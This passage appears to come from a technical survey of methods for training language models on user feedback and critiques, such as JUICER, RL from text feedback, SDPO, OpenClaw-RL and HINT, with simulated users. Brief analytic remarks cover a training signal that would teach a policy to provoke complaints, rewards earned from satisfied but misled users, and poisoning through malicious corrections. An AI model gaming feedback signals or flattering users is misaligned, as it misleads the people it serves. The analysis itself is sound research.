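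Scheurer and colleagues also justify the procedure mathematically. Suppose the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to e^{βR}, where R is its quality and β is a constant. Nobody can sample from that policy directly, so they sample revisions and weight them:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta R_j}}$$

With β = 10, two revisions with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. As β grows, all the weight moves to the best revision, as in step 4. A correct weight would also divide by the probability of generating that revision. They couldn't compute this probability, so they assumed it was the same for every revision, which is a strong assumption.

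The selection in step 3 was fairly weak. Human judges preferred the selected revision to a random one 56% of the time. Choosing the longest revision did better, at 65%, but that rule suits short summaries of Reddit posts and would work badly for a user who wants less text.

### Chatbots that learn from complaints

Hancock and colleagues built a "self-feeding" chatbot that made small talk with crowdworkers, choosing each line from about 128,000 that people had written. After every user message, a classifier estimated whether the user was satisfied. When its score fell below 0.5, the bot apologized, asked what it should have said, and then moved on to a new topic without revising its reply. The bot thus used implicit feedback to decide when to ask for a critique.

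With only 1,000 training examples, the classifier reached 84% precision and 84% recall. Asking for feedback whenever the bot was unsure of its next response worked much worse. At the setting that best balanced precision and recall, this method caught 99% of the bad responses, but its precision was only 39%. A stricter setting raised precision to 50% but caught only 4% of the bad responses. A bot can be confident in a bad response, and it can be unsure because small talk often allows several good ones.

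The bot then learned to predict the user's answer from the conversation up to its mistake. The same network handled this task and ordinary dialogue, with a special token to mark the feedback. The bot also learned to imitate messages from satisfied users, which makes sense in small talk because both sides have the same role. The table shows how often the bot picked the right reply from 20 options.

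| Added training data | With 20,000 human examples | With 131,000 human examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 44.7% |
| 60,000 satisfied messages | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| 60,000 answers to the bot's question | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| Both | 39.7% | 46.3% |

Training on about 20,000 answers helped as much as training on 60,000 messages from satisfied users. Hancock and colleagues attribute this to each answer corresponding to a mistake the bot had made. Training the bot to imitate its own lines, even when the classifier had judged the user satisfied, lowered accuracy with 20,000 human examples from 30.3% to 22.7%.

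Shi, Dinan and colleagues added revisions in a system called JUICER. They started from conversations in which crowdworkers had rated every response and commented on each bad one. To imitate a deployed chatbot, they kept the ratings and the handwritten corrections for only 20% of the turns but left all the comments in place. They then:

1. trained a satisfaction classifier, and a "reply corrector" that takes the conversation, the bad response and the comment and writes a better response;
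2. used the classifier to label the other 80% of turns;
3. had the corrector write 60 candidates for each bad response, kept the one the classifier scored highest, and dropped the case if it rejected all of them;
4. retrained the chatbot, the 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 2, on the good responses and the corrections.

The corrector had only 1,376 handwritten corrections to learn from, so the team added cases in which the bot's own next response was good. On the test set, the corrector's F1, a measure of word overlap with the human corrections, was 20.2 with the comments and 18.4 without them.

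To filter out comments like "You are talking nonsense!", the team measured how similar each comment was to the bot's next response. High similarity suggested the comment contained something the bot could use. About 62% of cases passed. The filter raised the final chatbot's F1 from 18.0 to 18.5 on unfamiliar topics but did not raise it on familiar ones.

Crowdworkers who chatted with the bots rated 33.2% of the original model's responses as good, compared with 41.9% after JUICER. Fine-tuning on the handwritten corrections alone reached 39.4%, so the classifier and the corrector together added only 2.5 points. A version of JUICER that also trained the model to avoid bad responses reached 45.5%. It was the only one with a clearly higher overall rating than the original, at 3.34 out of 5 against 3.09.

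One result seems to contradict Hancock and colleagues. When the JUICER team trained BlenderBot 2 to produce the users' comments, its F1 on the test set fell from 14.7 to 12.6. This is likely because the comments described what was wrong, so the model learned to produce complaints. Most of the answers to Hancock's question, by contrast, included a line the bot could use, and the special token kept them apart from normal dialogue.

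JUICER also depends on users explaining what they dislike. Its classifier reached about 95% balanced accuracy (guessing scores 50%) on conversations in which crowdworkers had to comment on every bad response, but only 59.7% on messages from a public chatbot, whose users didn't have to comment.

### Critiques from paid annotators

Scheurer and colleagues had annotators describe the most important fault in each of 5,000 summaries of Reddit posts. The 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model that had written the summaries then revised them. Human judges compared the revisions with the original summaries and checked how often each version addressed the fault the annotator had named.

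| Text | Preferred to first draft | Fixes the named fault |
|---|---|---|
| Revision without the critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Revision with the critique | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Best of five with the critique | 69.1% | 57.4% |

A second attempt therefore helps somewhat even without a critique, as rewriting from scratch did in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. The critique made the model much more likely to fix the named fault, but had a smaller effect on which text people preferred. Even the best of five revisions left the fault unfixed over 40% of the time.

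The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the selected revisions. Judges preferred its summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 27.3% after fine-tuning on the first drafts and 28.9% after fine-tuning on the human summaries. Each percentage has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the advantage over fine-tuning on human summaries could be chance. In a separate evaluation, the win rate rose to 50.8% when a reward model trained on comparisons picked the best of 64 summaries, so critiques and comparisons apparently taught the model different things.

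In programming, unit tests can replace the uncertain selection step. Chen and colleagues took problems that CodeGen-Mono, a 6.1-billion-parameter model, had failed to solve in 30 attempts. Annotators explained what was wrong with one failed program per problem. One program added up the three smallest numbers in a list, and the annotator noted that the task asked for the three smallest positive numbers.

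Before any training, the model repaired few programs. Within ten attempts, it solved 13.8% of problems when given a critique of the program it was repairing, and 4.0% when given a critique of a different program. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned a copy of the model on 44 human repairs, after which it produced at least one working program for 78 of 128 further problems (61%). They trained the final model on these 78 programs, without the critiques.

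| Training data | Solved on first attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| The benchmark's own solutions | 22% |
| Programs repaired by people | 33% |
| Programs repaired by the model from human critiques | 36% |
| Programs critiqued and repaired by InstructGPT | 19% to 25% |

The test had only 100 problems, so the three-point gap between human and model repairs means little. The benchmark's own solutions may have failed to help because they looked less like CodeGen's usual code. The last row is hard to interpret because InstructGPT wrote the repairs as well as the critiques. Of 50 sampled InstructGPT critiques, though, 14% listed nothing to fix and 8% were irrelevant.

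Scheurer and colleagues concluded that only the largest models could follow a critique. When they told GPT-3 models to delete particular words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter version got it exactly right 38.5% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter version 8.2%. That conclusion is out of date, since more recent work uses critiques to train an 8-billion-parameter model.

### Reinforcement learning from text feedback

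Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt a task, receive a critique and try again. Qwen3-235B, a far larger model, wrote the critiques, and no users were involved. They measured success on the first attempt, without a critique.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward both attempts, but the model may then get better only at using critiques. Song and colleagues add one of two objectives to prevent this.

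#### Distilling the second attempt into the first

In self-distillation, the policy writes a revision y′ with the critique in its prompt, and the update changes the probability of y′ given the original prompt alone. For N attempts y₁ to y_N at the same task, the direction is

$$A(y')\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y'|x), \qquad A(y') = R(x,y') - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(x,y_i)$$

The baseline is the average reward of the first attempts. If two of eight first attempts and all eight revisions are correct, the baseline is 0.25 and every revision gets an advantage of 0.75. The more usual baseline is the average reward of the revisions, which would make every advantage 1 − 1 = 0, so the policy would learn nothing from eight correct answers. When critiques work well, all eight revisions are often correct. If each has a 95% chance of being right, all eight are right 66% of the time.

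Strictly, the update should also include the ratio π(y′|x) / π(y′|x, y, c), because the policy generated y′ with the critique in its context. This ratio is a product over the answer's tokens. If each token in a 100-token answer is 5% less likely without the critique, the ratio is about 0.006, and small differences between answers change it a lot. Song and colleagues dropped the ratio, which introduced some bias but made training more stable and gave better results than clipping it.

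If A is 1 for a correct revision and 0 for a wrong one, the method becomes the fine-tuning used by Scheurer and colleagues. In Song's tests, this version did worse than subtracting a baseline, which also let the policy learn from failed revisions.

#### Predicting the critique

In feedback modeling, the policy learns to write the critique c that its answer y to prompt x received. The policy is given an instruction to criticize the answer, and the loss is −log π(c|x, y). Training maximizes the reward over both attempts minus λ times this loss. This method descends from Weston's forward prediction.

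Song and colleagues argue that learning to predict criticism can improve a model's answers because rewards are too rare early in training. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the model needs on the order of 1,000 attempts to get a usable estimate of how to change. A critique, however, arrives after every failure, and learning to predict it trains the same internal representations the model uses to answer. Their proof covers a simplified model learning from a fixed set of attempts.

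The policy can also critique its own answers when no critic is available. Feedback modeling made this self-revision more effective on logic puzzles and math, though the gains leveled off after a few rounds.

#### Results

GRPO, the baseline in the table, is a standard policy gradient method that compares each attempt with the average of its group. All figures are for first attempts. Language models scored the writing from 1 to 10.

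| Task | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME24, trained on DAPO | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
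| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Both methods beat GRPO on every task, by wide margins on two of the puzzles and modest ones in math. The results mostly support removing the critique from the prompt, since rewarding two attempts seldom improved the first attempt much. Binary Matrix is a large exception, where two-attempt GRPO alone went from 0.1% to 95%.

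When Song and colleagues replaced the critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, self-distillation did clearly worse on Knights and Knaves and on math. Explaining why an answer was wrong therefore helped more than only saying that it was wrong, as it had with Weston's teacher.

Some of the gain may come from the critic's size. A model with 235 billion parameters can include much of the solution in its critique, and the comparison doesn't include a Llama model trained directly on Qwen's answers. Song and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback may be noisy or subjective and would probably need filtering.

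In the running example, the two methods could treat a subjective wish very differently. In self-distillation, the reward depends on the original prompt, so a revision with three bullets and no methodology scores well for its bullets. The update then makes the whole revision more likely, including the omission. In feedback modeling, the policy learns to predict how likely a reader is to ask to remove the methodology. If one reader in ten does, the best prediction is 10%, and the policy is trained to omit the methodology only when that request is in the prompt.

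## Training on the user's next message token by token

When Song and colleagues distill a revised answer into the model, every token in it becomes more probable, including those unrelated to the user's complaint. Kleine Buening and colleagues show the model the user's reply and have it rescore the response the user has already seen instead of generating a revision, so each token gets its own advantage. In the running example, training can then lower the probability of the paragraph's opening words and leave the correctly reported findings alone.

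The method is called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). Hübotter and others had introduced it shortly before, to learn from feedback such as the output of a failed program.

### Rescoring the response

The model reads the same response twice. On the first pass, its prompt is the conversation x, and it gives the probability of each token y_i after the tokens before it. For the second pass, Kleine Buening and colleagues insert the follow-up message o after the user's request. They introduce it as "a future user message" and instruct the model to "use this to guide your answer to the user prompt". With this second prompt, the model is the hindsight policy. The advantage of a token is the change in its log-probability:

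$$A_i = \log \pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Suppose the model answers a request with a paragraph that begins with "The", and the user replies, "I asked for bullets". Given only the request, the model assigns "The" a probability of 0.40. When the prompt also includes the user's reply, the probability falls to 0.05, so the word's advantage is log(0.05/0.40), or about −2.08. A word whose probability doesn't change gets an advantage of zero. In one of Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a drafted email in a formal tone, and "Quick", "Hey" and "Just" get large negative advantages.

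The loss compares the two distributions over all possible next tokens at every position:

$$L = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\big\|\, \bar\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\big)$$

The bar means the hindsight policy stays fixed during an update. Otherwise, training could also reduce the loss by making the model ignore users' replies.

In their experiments, Kleine Buening and colleagues use a cheaper policy gradient update that needs only the advantage of one token per position. They prove that both versions give the same update on average if the policy wrote the response itself. Individual updates can still look very different, as a simplified first position shows:

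| First token | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.40 | 0.05 | −2.08 |
| A bullet mark | 0.10 | 0.80 | +2.08 |
| Anything else | 0.50 | 0.15 | −1.20 |

A model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. Per unit of learning rate, a step on the full loss lowers the score of "The" by 0.34, raises the bullet mark's score by 0.33, and hardly changes the rest. The one-token update for "The" lowers its score by 1.25, raises the bullet mark's by 0.21, and raises all other tokens' scores by a combined 1.04. This update distributes the increase according to the tokens' current probabilities, so most of it goes to other ways of starting a paragraph. The bullet mark's score rises sharply only when the policy samples a bullet mark, which happens one time in ten in this example.

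### Logs written by other models

For WildChat, where older OpenAI models wrote the responses, Kleine Buening and colleagues keep the same loss but average it over logged triples:

$$\hat L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,o)\sim D}\left[\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\big\|\, \bar\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\big)\right]$$

They acknowledge that this is biased compared with training on the policy's own responses. The two distributions are compared at positions in GPT-4's text, some of which the policy might never reach. They also tried to estimate the missing token probabilities by fine-tuning a model on the logged responses, but this made no meaningful difference in preliminary experiments.

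They describe the one-token update as unbiased for this loss too, which is true only if the developer samples a fresh token from the current policy at each logged position. If the update uses the logged token instead, a log of responses written in paragraphs has no examples with a bullet mark as the first token, so training would teach the policy to avoid "The" without teaching it to use bullets.

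The loss also treats each position separately. By the third sentence of the paragraph, the hindsight policy has two sentences of prose in its context and may continue in prose. A complaint about format therefore probably affects the first few tokens most, while the request to leave out the methodology applies wherever the methodology begins.

### Why the sign comes out right

In probability theory, conditioning on a message has a standard meaning under which this method would fail. By Bayes' rule, a literal posterior over responses would give

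$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, o)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(o \mid x, y)}{p(o \mid x)}$$

so the advantage would be positive for any response that makes the user's message more likely. Suppose the model writes a paragraph 70% of the time and bullets 30% of the time, and that "I asked for bullets" follows 20% of the paragraphs and 1% of the bulleted summaries. The overall chance of the complaint is 14.3%. After reading it, a Bayesian would be 98% sure that the response was a paragraph. The paragraph's advantage would be +0.34 and that of the bullets −2.66. Training on these numbers would teach the policy to provoke the complaint.

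SDPO avoids this by prompting the hindsight policy to use the user's message as guidance, so a model that follows instructions gives a higher probability to the response the user wanted. A literal posterior would instead estimate which response the user received. The sign of the advantage therefore depends on the wording of the prompt and on how well the model follows it. The sign should reverse if the model is instead prompted to infer what the assistant had written before the complaint.

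*SD-Search* (2026) describes a similar dependence in models that learn to write search queries. The teacher's prompt contains earlier attempts, each labeled correct or incorrect. The teacher tends to reaffirm queries in attempts labeled correct and move probability away from those in attempts labeled incorrect.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical justification, in which SDPO implicitly maximizes the user's hidden reward. It rests on two assumptions that they call idealized. The first is that users tend to send messages that bring them a high reward:

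$$p(o \mid x, y) \propto p(o \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y,o)}$$

The second is that the hindsight policy behaves like a Bayesian posterior, which is the very assumption that gives the paragraph a positive advantage. Taken together, and averaged over the messages a user might send, they imply

$$\mathbb{E}_o\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, o)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right] = r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y)$$

where r(x,y) is the average reward and Z(x,y) makes the probabilities of the messages add up to 1. The algebra is correct, but it doesn't support the claim that SDPO maximizes r(x,y), because Z depends on the response. In DPO, Z(x) depends only on the prompt and cancels. Here, suppose that a bulleted summary increases the user's reward by 5 whatever the user writes next. Then r rises by 5, log Z rises by 5, and the advantage stays the same. A response that is better in every case gets no credit for it.

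The remaining term on the right-hand side is a KL divergence between the messages that follow this response and the messages that follow the prompt in general. It can't be negative, and it is largest for responses that draw the most unusual replies, whether furious or delighted. The first assumption is plausible, since a complaint may be the most rewarding thing to write after a bad answer, but that doesn't make the answer good. The case for SDPO therefore has to come from experiments.

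### Results on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on the 14,000 WildFeedback conversations that contain at least one follow-up message, which yielded about 50,000 interaction triples. They kept only the last five messages of long conversations. They chose the learning rate by trying four values on Qwen3-4B and used the same settings for every model. The table shows scores before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit format instructions, the ArenaHard-v2 columns cover math and coding problems and creative writing, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

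| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

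Qwen3-8B improved on all five measures. Qwen3-4B gained far more on AlpacaEval than Qwen3-8B did, but lost about an eighth of its score on the hard prompts. Its large AlpacaEval gain may be partly because the learning rate was chosen using that model. Most of the other changes are small, and the table has no margins of error. The largest gains are on benchmarks where a language model compares responses. Scores on IFEval, which a program can check, rose by at most 1.3 points.

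Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that SDPO works best when the model can reliably interpret a reply. This fits the prompt's role, since a weak model may not turn a complaint into guidance. However, the two Olmo models, which are the same size, gained similarly little even though one had more alignment training.

The same procedure also worked, though less well, on conversations that had not been searched for feedback. Qwen3-8B trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations reached 50.7 on AlpacaEval, a gain about half as large as the one from WildFeedback, which keeps roughly 3% of the original conversations. Its scores rose to 84.5 on IFEval and 14.0 on creative writing, fell to 13.4 on the hard prompts, and stayed about the same on MMLU-Pro.

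The advantages suggest why random conversations did little damage. In one example, a user asks for a short email about a project and then writes "What is 27*4?" The advantages are close to zero throughout the email, because the unrelated question barely changes how the model would have written it. In some such cases, the advantages are slightly positive, especially for tokens the model had been unsure about. Kleine Buening and colleagues show these results for selected examples but don't measure how often they occur. Even small positive values could add up in a log full of new topics and push the policy toward the older models' answers, which had been harmful in supervised fine-tuning.

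A useful control would replace each user reply with one from another conversation, or with a fixed message such as "Please give a better answer." Without such a control, it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from what the users wrote and how much from having the model reconsider its answer.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested personalization with simulated users, one of whom preferred concise, casual summaries for beginners. After 50 interactions with this user, the trained Qwen3-4B beat the original model in more than 85% of comparisons, and in more than 95% after 200. When the researchers reversed the user's preference after 250 interactions, the model quickly reversed its style. Qwen3-8B played the user and judged the summaries. The researchers instructed it to react only to how well the response matched the user's profile, so every reply was about the response, unlike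 many messages in WildChat.

### Filtering the reply before training

SDPO can also turn the user's wish to leave out the methodology into a general habit, because the words that begin that section get negative advantages. SDPO can't hide the complaint from the writer, as the restricted version of DRIFT does, because the complaint is its only training signal.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, raise this objection and propose a remedy. They have the original model split each user reply into components and check each one against the request. A component is a Fix if every fully valid answer would have to satisfy it, as with "I asked for bullets", and a Spec if only some valid answers would, as with "leave out the methodology". A component that is ambiguous, contradictory or unrelated is Null and produces no training target.

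Only the Fixes go into the hindsight policy's prompt. The loss also has a second term that keeps the trained policy close to the original model's distribution without feedback:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{hindsight}}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{original}})$$

The p that minimizes this sum is a compromise between the two distributions. In the three-token example above, with λ = 1, the best probability for "The" is 0.20 instead of 0.05, and for the bullet mark 0.41 instead of 0.80. The anchor makes the policy change less in response to each reply, whether right or wrong.

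A second set of trained weights handles the Specs. It reads the request and the new answer, then either keeps the answer or suggests a refinement. For the next report, it would have to infer from the request whether the reader is likely to want the methodology. If the request gives no hint, it can do no better than keep the answer.

The original model builds the training targets for both sets of weights, so the method needs neither a stronger teacher nor a separate reward model. Li and colleagues report that it performs strongly across different base models on MemoryBench, which uses simulated feedback, and WildFB, which is drawn from real conversations.

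### Scores and hints from an assistant in use

In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticize SDPO for leaving the correction implicit in the user's message. They use a separate judging model to extract the correction, and train the policy while people are using it. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that can work with files on a user's computer. Each exchange goes to a server, where the judge processes the reply and training begins after every 16 samples. The user doesn't have to wait for the judging or the training.

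The judge scores each response +1 if the user's reply shows that the task progressed as expected, −1 if the user wants something redone or changed, and 0 if the reply is unclear. The system can query the judge several times and take the majority vote. The paragraph in the running example would get −1. Each prompt has only one response, so there is no group average to subtract, and the score becomes the advantage of every token in the paragraph.

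The judge's prompt contains the response and the reply but not the original request, so the judge can't check whether "I asked for bullets" is true or whether the methodology was a new demand. The scoring instructions also count thanks or moving on as success, which is risky if users can't see whether the task succeeded. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated customers who couldn't see this, and 80% of the attempts a model learned from were failures that the customers had thanked it for.

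If the reply contains a useful correction, the judge also condenses it into a hint of one to three sentences, much like the critiques in the previous section. For example: "Use bullet points and leave out the methodology." The policy with this hint in its prompt acts as the teacher. Every scored reply provides a number, but only some provide a hint, so Wang and colleagues add the two losses:

$$L = w_{\text{score}}\,L_{\text{score}} + w_{\text{hint}}\,L_{\text{hint}}$$

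with both weights equal to 1 by default.

#### Choosing and limiting the hints

A hint can make the teacher assign high probability to tokens that the student almost never produces, which makes training unstable. Wang and colleagues therefore generate three hints for each reply. At every position in the response, they compare the student's four most probable tokens with the teacher's four most probable tokens under each hint. They select the hint for which the student and teacher share the most tokens over the whole response.

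Suppose the student's top four opening tokens are "The", "This", "In" and a bullet mark. With one hint, the teacher's top four are a bullet mark, an asterisk, a dash and "1.", so the two lists share one token. With another, the teacher's top four are "The", "This", "Three" and a bullet mark, so the lists share three. This position therefore counts in favor of the second hint.

An empty hint would defeat this rule, because it would leave the teacher identical to the student and give a perfect overlap. Wang and colleagues partly prevent this by instructing the judge to write only concrete, actionable hints. In practice, the rule helped. With a 32-billion-parameter policy, the method needed an average of 12.5 sessions to learn users' preferences, compared with 15.8 when it used scores alone, without hints. Picking hints at random took 16.1 sessions, which was no better than using none.

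As a second safeguard, in the experiments with personal assistants, Wang and colleagues clip the difference between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities for a token to between −1 and 1. The −2.08 for "The" becomes −1, as if its probability had fallen by a factor of 2.7 instead of 8. They then multiply the result by the student's probability for the token, rescaled so that the probabilities of the student's top four tokens add up to 1. If those four probabilities add up to 0.80 before rescaling, "The" has a weight of 0.5 and an advantage of −0.5.

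In a separate experiment on solving problems with tools, the model's answers kept getting longer without this limit. By the end, half of them hit the maximum length, compared with a fifth with the limit.

Users needed far fewer sessions when the update considered several tokens at each position. They needed 10.3 sessions on average with the top four tokens and 9.8 with the top twenty, but 31.0 with only the token in the response. Kleine Buening and colleagues also used the one-token update, but with the user's whole message instead of hints, and with different models and data. The result isn't a test of SDPO, but it suggests that the one-token update, which takes less compute, may waste much of the information in a reply.

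#### How quickly it learned

Wang and colleagues simulated three users with Qwen3-32B. Each session involved one school math problem, and the user's opening message never mentioned their preferences. The researchers counted the sessions until the model's first response satisfied the user in three sessions in a row. The table gives averages over the three users and five runs. In joint training the users shared one model, while in separate training each had their own. Mem0 and Cognee are memory systems that store information from earlier sessions and add it to the prompt, without changing the model.

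| Method | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores alone | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints alone | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

(The three users' figures for scores and hints in joint training actually average 10.4.)

Combining scores and hints was clearly better than using either alone, but it was faster than the memory systems only in joint training. In separate training the averages were nearly equal, and one of the three users did considerably better with Mem0 (13.4 sessions against 19.2). Wang and colleagues suggest that joint training helped because the three users' preferences are related. A simpler explanation is that three users supply training samples about three times as fast as one. By the time each user reaches the tenth session, the model has also learned from roughly 20 sessions with the other two.

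The preferences were simple style rules that a short program could check. A student disliked signs of AI writing such as bold text and numbered lists, a teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!" The session counts don't measure whether the solutions and grades were correct. In one published example, the comment "Correct answer: 189 hours" turned into several paragraphs of enthusiastic praise with emojis. Real users have vaguer and less consistent preferences, so the session counts are probably optimistic.

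Continuous training also lets users manipulate the model. Wang and colleagues warn that malicious corrections could poison it and that its weights could store private information. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that SDPO can't by itself distinguish a harmful request from a helpful one.

### Compressed hindsight

A hint has another advantage over raw feedback when an assistant takes many steps before anyone discovers a mistake. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, using agents that handle customer-service requests and shop on a simulated website. Their training method, HINT, closely resembles SDPO, but the feedback comes from tools and task outcomes instead of users' replies. After each attempt, the model itself reads the full record and writes a short diagnosis of each step. The teacher then rescores the original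 step with only that diagnosis, the tool's immediate response and the final outcome.

The table shows success rates for Qwen3-4B with different information in the teacher's prompt. Most figures come from a single training run. The table also includes GRPO, which uses no teacher, for comparison.

| Teacher's additional information | Customer service | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.2% | 21.8% |
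| A complete successful attempt | 22.5% | 17.4% |
| Final outcome | 28.2% | 33.9% |
| Tool's response | 30.4% | 37.5% |
| Diagnosis | 33.9% | 63.1% |
| All but the successful attempt (HINT) | 34.9% | 68.8% |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 65.0% |

The complete successful attempt contains the most information, but training with it made the agent worse than no training. Liu and colleagues explain that the teacher then rewards actions that match the demonstration, even when they make no sense in the student's situation. HINT slightly outperformed GRPO while using one attempt per task instead of eight and about half the computing time.

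In one failure, the agent invented a customer's name instead of asking for it, and the customer lookup tool returned only "user not found". Given that response, the teacher penalized mainly the invented name, but given the diagnosis, it penalized the choice of tool, because the agent should have asked the customer first. Across all steps where the agent chose the wrong tool, the diagnosis raised the share of the training signal on the tool's name from 2.2% to 37.6%. A user who writes only "That's wrong" gives the teacher about as little information as that error message did, while "I asked for bullets" is close to a diagnosis.

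HINT worked even though many of the diagnoses were unreliable. One of the researchers checked 75 of them and found that about a third were incorrect or useless. In HINT, a wrong diagnosis only distorts the scores for one step. Training the agent to imitate the corrected actions in the diagnoses reached only 29.1% on customer service, presumably because the agent learned to copy the wrong corrections too.

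Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, also found that giving the teacher raw feedback brought only modest gains in tasks with many steps. They trained the model to predict the feedback as well, as in Song and colleagues' feedback modeling, instead of shortening it. With Qwen3-8B, this raised success on customer-service tasks by 6.4 points over SDPO and 4.1 over GRPO. Here too, the feedback came from the environment, including tool outputs and the results of running code.

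*CARE* (2026), which deals with customer-service agents in commercial use, applies the correction only at the first wrong decision. Later decisions follow from a state that a corrected agent would never have reached, so they have no clear right answer to train on. The same rule would help when the user complains about the missing costs only after the French translation. SDPO would rescore the accurate translation, while CARE's rule would apply the correction to the English summary.

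## Generating feedback with simulated users and model critics

A chat log records only how the user replied to the response they got. In the running example, it shows what the user wrote after getting a paragraph, but not what they would have written after three bullets that still covered the methodology. A developer can instead have a language model play the user and react to any response, including ones that no person has seen. The personalization tests of SDPO and OpenClaw-RL used simulated users like this.

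Researchers also simulate users for practical reasons. Companies keep most of their logs private, and the public ones soon become outdated. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, note that the conversations in WildChat-1M date from April 2023 to May 2024. Reinforcement learning also needs more replies than people could write. According to *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), one training run needed about four million. *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (2024) describes two ways to use a simulator in training. The simulator can write a fixed set of conversations in advance or take the user's place while the policy learns.

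### The parts of a simulated user

A simulated user needs a goal, or it has no basis for objecting to anything. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives its simulated user a finished document that represents what the user would find satisfactory. Suh and colleagues give theirs only a summary of what a real WildChat user was trying to achieve. The simulated user may also have preferences that the policy can't see. For example, in a travel-booking task from Qian and colleagues, the policy has to ask what kind of flight or hotel the user prefers.

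A persona describes how the simulated user behaves. Suh and colleagues pick one at random from a list that includes an impatient user who expects short answers. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, argue that biographical details such as age and occupation are only indirect evidence of how someone writes, and that a goal without a persona produces a generic user. They describe the task and the behavior separately, so a developer can combine one task with many kinds of behavior.

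A simulator's design also covers what the user may reveal, and when. Wu and colleagues instruct their simulator to make vague requests early on, to make occasional mistakes, and not to copy from the goal document, but a language model may not follow such instructions. Qian and colleagues are stricter in a task where the policy must find out what a vague request left out. They withhold the list of missing details from the model that writes the user's replies, so it can't reveal them.

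The conversation also needs a stopping rule. Wu and colleagues' simulator ends the conversation when the simulated user's need is met or the assistant evidently can't help further. Suh and colleagues add a limit of five exchanges, which 91% of WildChat conversations stay within.

The last step is to evaluate the conversation. In Suh and colleagues' setup, two other language models read the whole conversation and the hidden goal, then score the conversation from 0 to 10. Qian and colleagues mostly use fixed rules. In their persuasion task, the user's opinion moves along a seven-step scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and the reward is the number of steps gained divided by six. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulator itself assesses each response in the first person.

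Here is a specification for the user in the running example:

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Goal | A summary of the pasted report in three bullet points |
| Hidden preference | No methodology |
| Behavior | Writes short messages and corrects mistakes without explaining |
| Disclosure | Mentions the methodology only if a response includes it or the model asks what to leave out |
| Stopping rule | Ends when the summary is right, or after five responses |
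| Verdict | 1 if the final summary is right, minus 0.1 for each correction |

After the paragraph, the simulated user could write, "I asked for bullets. And leave out the methodology." After three bullets that include the methodology, it could write, "Good, but drop the methodology." The second message, which isn't in the log, shows that the format is now right and only the user's own preference remains unmet.

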